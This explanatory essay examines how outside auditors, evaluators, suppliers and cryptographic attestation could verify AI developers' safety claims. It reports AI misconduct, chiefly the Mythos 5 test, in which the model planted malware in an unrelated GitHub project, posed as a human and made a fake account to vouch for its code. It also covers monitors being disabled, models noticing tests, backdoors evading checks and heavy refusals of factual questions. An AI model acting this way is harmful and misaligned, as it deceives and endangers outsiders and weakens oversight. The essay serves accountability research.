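A developer could reply that independence is worth little without knowledge. AISI had 43 runs to study, while Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic's staff also know how they trained each model and can examine its weights. An honest engineer at the company could probably tell an auditor more in an hour than an outsider could learn from a week of questioning the public model. The audit standards include a warning that an independent source may not be knowledgeable, which partly supports this reply.

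The comparison should also include dishonest sources, as the invented bank balances showed. A developer's deeper access helps to expose a false claim only if staff look in the right places and report what they find. Anthropic already had transcripts showing that Claude had broken into real systems, but did not notice until it reviewed them. Mowshowitz says events at OpenAI prompted that review.

An outsider's evidence has sometimes been more useful than the developer's, even when the outsider had less of it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was weak evidence in any case. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it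 had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

That claim was about a model's abilities, which outsiders can test fairly well. If a model had automated a whole field of research, people outside Anthropic would probably have noticed. They would have no comparable way of noticing a concealed aim, so METR's success in May is little evidence of how well outsiders can check claims about a model's intentions.

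What a developer reports from its deep access is most persuasive when it goes against the developer's own interest. Anthropic had little to gain from announcing a fourth incident, so the announcement is credible. Its statement that a much larger search found nothing else as serious deserves less weight, because it could have said the same after a careless search.

### METR's October 2026 review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of Anthropic's August claim. METR worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described its review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After the company commented, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all its conclusions.

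The reviewers could read passages that the public could not, and check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it described. They had to trust Anthropic for the underlying facts, including how much usage the monitors covered, what the tests had found and whether the list of incidents was complete. An auditor would call this inspection of a document that the audited entity wrote. The reviewers neither obtained confirmation from an outside party nor repeated Anthropic's tests.

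METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan unnoticed is less dangerous whatever its aims. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in 2025, when it found strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to evade detection reliably for a long time, and less against harms from a single action.

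Outsiders can also investigate this reason. In its review of an earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own estimates of the model's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. METR had not made the estimates for that review, so they resemble a record that an outside party keeps for its own purposes. But the reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and it doesn't show whether a model has hidden aims.

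METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. That doubt limits the value of its agreement, because a reviewer who would probably have said "low" either way gives readers little reason to change their minds.

Another difficulty is that "low" has no agreed meaning. Mowshowitz, reading the same public report, was inclined to call the risk medium. An auditor can compare $10 million with a bank's figure, but no record could settle this disagreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible,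 instead of concentrating on verifying the claims companies happen to make. This approach seems right for claims about a model's aims. But a developer could already give precise figures for the number of test runs or the share of use that is monitored, and an auditor could start by asking for them.

### What the public could not see

The internal version of the report contained examples, withheld from the public, that led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version acknowledges that the monitoring can be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic had a good reason to leave out the details, since future models might read the public version, but even a careful reader of that version would have overestimated the monitoring.

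Anthropic's public report estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. This mattered because Anthropic had set a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. METR, which had the private version and extensive other data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold.

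In both cases the withheld material made Anthropic's position look worse, and METR knew about it only because Anthropic had shared it. A developer that wanted to deceive its reviewers could also have left those passages out of the internal version. METR's findings are therefore good evidence that the public report was too reassuring on these points, but they can't show that the internal report was complete.

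Anthropic expanded METR's access in October 2026, when it began letting a METR team use its internal systems much as employees do, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. An evaluator with this access can look for records that nobody chose to show it, which makes selective disclosure harder. The access allows better inspection and reperformance, but the records are still the developer's own, and the access does not provide an outside party who could confirm them.

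It also leaves the public dependent on the evaluator. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which one was right, as well as its honesty.

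## Which outside organisations could confirm these claims, and how independent are they?

METR depends on Anthropic for most of what it knows about the company's internal systems, but an auditor could also get evidence from others. Government institutes and rival developers test models, cloud companies bill developers for computing, customers keep the answers they receive, and employees see the company's internal work. Each can confirm only some claims, and most have some tie to the developer.

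### Government institutes

AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It keeps its own results from tests of several developers' models, so an auditor could ask it which version of a model it tested, under what conditions, and what happened. To test alignment, AISI put three Anthropic models, one of them not yet released, through simulated scenarios in which they had the opportunity to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods and applies them to four leading models. AISI has also attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally, so it has first-hand knowledge of systems that most outsiders never see.

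Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it can't test a closed model before release without their cooperation, which they can refuse. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released that model in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had released a model that way. The institute did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, as it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). An auditor should ask the institute for a list of the models it received, because a developer's file of test reports would not show which models the developer hadn't submitted.

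Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so the institute could compare the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 with those of closed models without asking either Chinese developer for access.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with it since 2024, and *Major AI Firms Commit to US Government Pre-Release Model Testing* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release tests. CAISI could confirm that a test took place, but the public may not learn what it involved. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting new models, and that taking part was voluntary. An auditor told only that a model passed would need to know what the government had tested before giving the result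 much weight.

### The July 2026 cyber test

AISI's test of Mythos 5 is a rare case in which an outside evaluator and a developer each published a detailed analysis of the same conduct. AISI's *Incident Report* describes hacking exercises that AISI set for several models, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the technical report's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

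In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had to break into a small test network, but the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. It tried permitted methods first and failed. It then found that one of the test machines contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and decided to plant malware in a project there for the machine to download. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

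The model opened an account, submitted the malicious code and emailed the project's maintainers while pretending to be human. When another developer warned them about the code, the model created a second account to vouch for it. A maintainer refused the change, and the model was still pressing for approval when it used up its allotted computing power. AISI investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm.

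GitHub and the maintainers had their own records of much of this. An auditor could ask the maintainers for the emails and GitHub for the account records without going through AISI or Anthropic. These records would fully qualify as external confirmation of what the model did to outsiders. They would not establish what the model understood about the people it was writing to, which both published analyses tried to work out.

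Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported the institute's experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Records and access | Ran the original test and recorded it; had no information about the model's training | Built and trained the model; could also test an unreleased research model |
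| Main method | Simulated copies of the test, and direct questions to the model about its scope | Repeated replays of the transcript without real internet access |
| Result when the experimenters emphasised real people | Mythos 5 kept taking unsanctioned actions | Attacks began in 13% of early replays, down from 83% |
| Newer Anthropic models | Fewer unsanctioned actions, but more statements that they were being tested | Attacks began in 0% to 13% of replays |

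The experiments in the third row changed different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. AISI gave the model clearer evidence that the target was a real person. Anthropic got its large drop by editing the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Mythos 5 may therefore have had the relevant facts but not given them enough weight until its reasoning stated them. Its answers to AISI's direct questions fit this reading, since it often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that doing so would harm real people. Anthropic's edits made little difference once the attack was well under way. The model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers.

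The organisations agree about what happened and that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that they differ over why newer models did better. In its study of earlier incidents, Anthropic had credited changes in training for a similar improvement, though it was wary of generalising from simulations. AISI said it could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or more alert to tests. AISI's caution seems right, because a model can still suspect it is being tested when an old transcript is replayed.

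AISI also thought that Mythos 5 might be engaging in "motivated reasoning", because its mistakes always favoured the conclusion that its targets were simulated. AISI said it lacked the training information and further experiments needed to confirm this. Anthropic has the training records, but they may not be enough to settle the question. It found no single cause when it searched its training data for the source of similar biased reasoning in the earlier incidents.

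Both parties had a stake in the explanation. AISI had designed the test, so it would look better if the model was to blame, while Anthropic would look better if a faulty test was to blame. Even so, AISI conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Their agreement on the basic facts is stronger evidence because their interests conflicted, but both worked from AISI's transcripts and would have shared any error in them.

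AISI is also giving METR transcripts and access for an independent review, but AISI is one of METR's donors. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, so readers can check the review for that disclosure.

### Non-profit and commercial evaluators

METR can confirm the results of its own tests and, increasingly, some facts about what happens inside developers. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

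METR's access has since grown. According to its *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another did the same at OpenAI later in the year with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such tests are better evidence about a monitoring system than a description of it, because the evaluators see for themselves what it misses. Three weeks of failed attacks would be weaker evidence that the system works, since a more patient attacker might still succeed.

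Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate the incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. The agreement also gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which lets it look for incidents that Anthropic has not reported.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company can normally log what people do on its machines, so a dishonest developer could learn which files the evaluators had opened and prepare for their next question. Evaluators could reduce this risk by copying important records early and choosing samples at random.

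Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help clients adopt Claude. An audit firm with a similar arrangement would have to consider whether it could accept the client. The partnership gives Accenture a commercial reason to avoid publishing findings unfavourable to Anthropic, though it does not make Accenture's findings wrong.

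### Rival developers

Competitors have the skills to test each other's models and little reason to overlook faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

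Anthropic's praise for o3 is credible because Anthropic had nothing to gain by giving it. Criticism of a rival needs more checking, ideally by an outsider who can repeat the test. Two developers that regularly examine each other might also become lenient, since each could expect retaliation for a harsh report.

Rivals also depend on each other for access. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, although it said it would still allow safety testing. A developer can still test a rival's public models without a formal exchange. In 2026 Lynch and colleagues ran Anthropic's simulations on the company's own models and on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An auditor could ask for the saved transcripts and compare them with what each of those developers says about its models. But rivals know nothing first-hand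 about each other's internal models, monitoring or unpublished tests.

### Cloud and chip suppliers

Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that companies that rent out computers could keep records for regulators and help verify what AI developers report. These companies would not necessarily have to read the developer's data, because training a large model tends to keep many closely connected chips busy for weeks, whereas the load from serving customers rises and falls with demand.

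Suppose a supplier confirms that a developer used 20 million chip-hours over three months. The developer says it used 12 million to train its new model and 5 million to serve customers. The remaining 3 million equal a quarter of the declared training run, which is enough for substantial further training after the safety tests, but the developer might equally have used them on failed experiments. The auditor learns from the supplier how much use the developer has to explain, but still depends on the developer for the explanation.

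The auditor would send the request to the supplier's billing department and ask for every account in the name of the developer or its subsidiaries. Nvidia and other chip makers could help identify any second supplier. They know who bought their chips, though not always who uses them now or what for.

Cloud companies are less independent of developers than most banks are of their depositors. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also rent it computers, and Microsoft has done both with OpenAI. A supplier that owns part of a developer loses money if an audit damages the developer's value. The supplier's billing records are still useful, partly because its own auditors examine its revenue, but an informal assurance from its managers would deserve much less weight. Google also develops competing models, so it could gain as well as lose from an audit that damages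 Anthropic.

### Customers

Customers' logs of their requests and the model's answers can show what the model did in ordinary use, and together customers see far more of a model than any evaluator does. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, a test with 43 runs has a 0.4% chance of showing it, while logs from 30,000 independent sessions have a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

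Customers may not recognise a model's misbehaviour. A company that uses a model to write software may never find a subtle flaw that the model introduced on purpose, and it may have deleted the log by the time anyone asks. An auditor would therefore learn more from a random sample of sessions than from asking customers whether they have had any problems.

Auditors should choose which customers to ask. A developer's list of references will favour satisfied customers, and some large customers also invest in the developer or resell its model. The US Foodservice fraud showed that people will sign false statements to please an important business partner. This risk is smaller when the auditor has many customers to ask, since a developer would struggle to get all of them to lie.

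Privacy is also an obstacle, because the logs may contain medical records or trade secrets. A customer could search its own logs using the auditor's instructions and report only the results. The auditor would depend on the customer to search correctly, but could check this by repeating the search on a small sample of logs with the sensitive details removed.

### Employees

Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a report leaves something out. An engineer may remember a test that the developer never published or a monitor that stopped working for a month, and no cloud supplier or customer could tell an auditor about either. What employees say still counts as inquiry, so the auditor should treat it mainly as a lead to documents or logs.

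Interviews with employees add little to the official account if managers choose the interviewees and sit in on the meetings. Anthropic has given its employees permission to share confidential information about the break-ins with METR. An auditor would get more from this permission if it could pick interviewees from a full staff list and offer current and former employees a private way to report concerns.

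Employees can also have financial reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that could have stripped departing staff of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. Even with legal protection, employees who own shares still have a reason to hope that the auditor finds nothing. An employee's adverse report is therefore more persuasive than a reassuring one, although someone with a grievance may exaggerate.

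### Who pays, and who can edit the findings?

FrontierMath shows how an outside test can look more independent than it is. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced this set of difficult mathematics problems in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only after this announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

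Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch founder, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. He acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken its verbal agreement.

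When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI's earlier, higher score may still have been accurate, because OpenAI may have used more computing power, the released model was not identical, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Readers could weigh these explanations only because Epoch had run the test itself.

The funder could see the test's answers, and the public did not know about the funding. Both were more serious than the funding itself, since companies also pay their financial auditors and a developer's money can pay for a good test. An evaluator can avoid both by naming its funders when it publishes a test and keeping its problems private.

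METR has gone further than most financial auditors in avoiding money from the companies it evaluates. It runs on donations, refuses funding from AI companies, and does not take donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could keep operating for a while if it lost a developer's goodwill. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from developers, and losing that or its access would limit what it could test.

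Outside evaluators are less independent in deciding what to publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it removed some details from the published report, including extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, a member of METR's staff, said none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone. He considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a publication that was not meant as formal oversight. An audit that regulators or investors rely on would need stricter terms.

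Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review. The November terms are an improvement because they let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, so a developer can no longer use a redaction to hide that evidence is missing. It would be better still if a second outsider could read the full version and say whether the redactions were justified.

### The proposed assurance levels

"Independently audited" could describe anything from a week of tests on a public model to years of work inside a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

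AAL-1 is close to the better outside assessments that developers already arrange. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2 they get more non-public information and examine the whole organisation, so they can check more of what the company tells them. At AAL-3 they rely on the company's word even less. AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer, and would be strong enough to support a treaty between states. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for the industry and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

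A developer might claim that a monitor reads 25% of the risky actions in its coding tools. At the first level, an auditor might read the design documents, run some test actions and ask engineers about the rest. At the second, the auditor might sample the raw logs from a random week and recalculate the percentage. A more demanding audit would also check that the logs were complete, perhaps by comparing the amount of activity in them with a cloud supplier's usage records. At the highest level, the auditor would have to assume that the developer might run a second, unlogged system, and would need a way to detect it.

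The scale mainly measures how hard it would be to mislead the auditor, which is the right emphasis after Wirecard. But a single level can cover claims backed by evidence of very different strength. An auditor could verify a developer's computing use to a high standard and still have only behavioural tests as evidence about a model's aims. Readers would learn more from a level for each claim than from one for the whole company.

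### What laws and commitments require

Illinois has the firmest requirement. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Requiring a developer to undergo an audit does not by itself oblige its customers, or a cloud company in another state, to answer the auditor's questions. The auditor will usually need the developer to authorise these requests, as companies authorise their banks to answer financial auditors. Regulators could ask developers to sign an authorisation covering all suppliers and evaluators at the start of every audit. The auditor could then write to any of them without revealing to the developer which ones it had chosen, and a refusal to sign would be visible immediately.

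The White House Accord on Super Intelligence moves faster but is voluntary. Anthropic, which signed it in September 2026, describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. The companies hire the auditors, and a voluntary pledge cannot compel third parties to give the auditors evidence. Companies could write access to third parties into the contracts they are now signing.

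In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used companies' public disclosures to score them on eight commitments from 2023. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. This method may underrate companies that kept a commitment without disclosing it, and it can't detect false reports of keeping one.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found no suitable evaluator. The code also calls for giving evaluators enough access, information and time. These terms help evaluators produce their own test results, but don't give them a right to question the developer's suppliers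 or customers.

The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, also lets the European Commission demand information from developers and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, even if the developer would prefer another evaluator. METR is contracted to give technical help to the Commission's AI Office, so the same small group of specialists may both advise the regulator and assess the companies it regulates.

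Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the Call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. The Call gives auditors no power to seek evidence from third parties. Signatories also promised to share alerts about serious incidents, so other companies and governments could hold dated copies of a developer's original account. An auditor could use these copies to check whether the developer later changed its account, but would still have to ask the victims whether the original was true.

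## Can hardware or cryptography confirm what was tested?

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that behavioural tests of a released model can't prove that it has the same weights as the model an evaluator tested earlier. An auditor could compare the two sets of weights, but developers rarely share them. Researchers have worked out ways to make the comparison without the developer handing over the weights, some using special chips and others using only mathematics.

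### One test, from fingerprint to deployment

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete procedure based on chips. Suppose an auditor uses it to test whether a model working as a programmer will switch off the software that monitors it. The test has 1,000 coding tasks, each of which gives the model a chance to switch that software off.

The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Publishing the hash commits the developer to one exact model without revealing the weights. The developer should do this before it learns what the test contains, since it could otherwise train the model to pass before committing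 to it.

The test runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory to stop the computer's owner from reading or changing it. Before uploading anything, the auditor and the developer check that the enclave is genuine. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes such a check for Nvidia's chips. The checker sends the chip a single-use number, and the chip returns a signed report. The new number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a fresh one. The report also contains a fingerprint of the enclave's software, which anyone can compare with the published code.

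The auditor then uploads the tasks and the scoring code, and the developer uploads the weights. Both encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them, which keeps the tasks hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the auditor. The enclave computes fingerprints of everything it received and runs the test. Suppose the model switches off the monitor in none of the 1,000 tasks.

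The chip signs a record, called an attestation, that contains the result and the fingerprints of the weights and the test. It signs with a secret key that is supposed never to leave the chip, and anyone can check the signature using a public key from the chip's maker. If someone altered the result or either fingerprint, the signature would no longer match. The enclave publishes the attestation in a public log. The auditor checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint of the weights matches the one the developer published at the start.

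After release, the developer runs the model in another enclave. The software there computes the fingerprint of the weights it loads and stops if that fingerprint doesn't match the one in the log. Each customer can receive the model's answer with an attestation that links it to the tested weights.

Parts of this already exist as commercial services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft runs language models in enclaves and publishes an externally verifiable policy specifying the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). An auditor would want such a policy to cover the model's safeguards too.

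An exact match can be stricter than an auditor needs. Developers update their models often, and even a harmless correction changes the fingerprint, just as secret retraining would. After each update, the developer has to repeat the test or get an attestation that links the new version to the old one. Schnabl's team built such a link for a compressed model by having the enclave compress the weights and sign the fingerprints of both versions. This attestation proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. In their trial, the compressed model correctly answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

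### What the protection costs

The 2025 prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, which do most AI work. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an unprotected graphics chip produced 202. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. If each of the 1,000 coding tasks used 10,000 tokens, the test would cost $580 instead of $12 and take one machine about nine weeks instead of 14 hours.

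Graphics chips with their own protected mode have removed most of this slowdown. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4–8% less text in that mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 chips with well-configured software, and 30–40% without it. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but Chrapek and Copik, at ETH Zurich, measured a loss not much higher than 1–3% on older chips.

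*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says hardware could verify the result of a specific safety evaluation, but calls the lack of multi-chip support the central limitation. The B200 measurements are also relevant to that limitation because they include models spread over eight chips. Eight chips are enough to run some very large models, but a large training run needs hundreds or thousands, and training in protected mode was 10–13% slower even on eight.

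### The chip maker as confirming party

An auditor who accepts an attestation trusts the chip's maker, much as an auditor confirming a cash balance trusts the bank. Both are outside the audited entity. The bank checks the balance in its own ledger, but the chip maker has no knowledge of the test and vouches just for its chips, which are meant to sign only true records. The chip sits in a data centre that belongs to the developer or its cloud supplier, so the auditor also relies on the chip's protection against tampering.

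The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had found a way to forge attestations for Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Nvidia's description of the H100's protected mode excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the threats it covers, as noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that the makers deliberately gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep the protection fast. Customers therefore depend on the cloud operator to guard the machines, as well as on the maker to design them properly. That works when a hospital rents a computer from a cloud company and both want to keep strangers out. In an audit, however, the people with access to the machine may work for the company being audited. An attestation from a developer's own data centre therefore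 deserves less trust than one from an independently guarded building. The safest arrangement would be to run the test on the auditor's premises, with the weights still encrypted.

Some chip makers also have a stake in the result. The 2025 prototype used enclaves from Amazon, which is an Anthropic investor, so it would have a stake in any attestation about a Claude model. Google makes AI chips with their own attestation system, and if it tested Gemini on those chips, it would be confirming its own claim. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But each additional enclave receives a copy of the weights and the test, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

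### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers used in it, which for an AI model are the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights as a fingerprint does but also lets the developer prove things about them later. The developer then runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights turn a given input into a given output. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without having to trust a chip maker.

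Checking is quick because the auditor doesn't redo the arithmetic. A model's calculations consist largely of very long sums, and many proof systems handle these with a method called sumcheck. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that sumcheck reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the developer sends a simple polynomial that must agree with its previous answer, and the auditor replies with a random number. The developer's next answer must match the polynomial's value at that number.

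If the developer lied about the total, at least one of its polynomials must be wrong. Two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points, so a wrong one survives a random check with probability at most d/p, where p is the number of values the auditor can choose from. If d is 2, the lie survives all 30 rounds with probability at most 60/p. Since p can have 77 digits, the risk is negligible.

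Producing the proof is the slow part. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, needed 46 minutes to prove one output of a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters (weights). *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 23 days for the commitments.

That estimate was based on a separate proof for each token. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once, which takes much less computation. Xia and colleagues list one that handles 86 tokens a minute for a model with 270 million parameters. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, on a single H100. At that rate, proving the monitoring test's 10 million tokens would take a little over two days.

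Attestable's system handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time, so longer tasks wouldn't fit. A bigger problem for an auditor is that, according to noze, the company had not said by August 2026 which proof system it uses, so outsiders couldn't check how hard it would be to produce a false proof. Until they can, they have to trust Attestable much as they would trust a chip maker.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof designed specifically for audits. First the auditor announces how it will compute the score, then the developer commits to the weights, and then the auditor chooses the test texts. This order prevents the developer from training the model on the texts before committing. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the main parts of the proof took 131 seconds to generate, and checking took less than half a second.

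The developer sees the texts in this procedure, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. The score also measures something narrower than the monitoring test does. It might show that the model assigns a high probability to a refusal after a harmful request, but it wouldn't show what the model does over 10,000 tokens of programming when it could switch off its monitor.

Auditors can use a check that takes much less computation if the developer is willing to reveal a little information. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals selected parts of it, including some of the weights. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds.

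If the auditor may use all the weights, ordinary reperformance could be enough. Rounding errors usually make it hard to tell a rerun of the same model from a run of a slightly altered one. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that an auditor with the right records can reproduce a model's calculations exactly, even on a different type of Nvidia chip.

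### Proofs about training

A fingerprint identifies a finished model but does not show how the developer trained it. An auditor might want to know whether the training data included the answers to a safety test. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give the auditor its data, its code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

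The main check relies on a model doing unusually well, for a while, on examples it has just learned from. If the ninth saved copy came from training on the ninth batch of data, it should do better on that batch than on others. The auditor can test this on 1% of the examples. The developer must also train on its data in a random order that depends on a fingerprint of the whole dataset, which makes it very hard to invent another dataset that would lead to the same model. The new checks use about 1.3% of the computing power of the original training run. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

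The auditor can't use this check on data that the developer has hidden, because the auditor has no examples to test. Instead, the auditor has to repeat part of the training and see whether the weights come out the same. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If a developer added a modest amount of extra data to one segment and the auditor repeated three at random, the auditor would have a one-in-six chance of repeating the altered one. Choi and colleagues accept that small additions could escape detection, including ones that plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves.

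The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions, because nobody knows the data in advance. These gaps are serious for alignment claims because developers use reinforcement learning to shape their models' behaviour, and a small amount of training can change rare behaviour.

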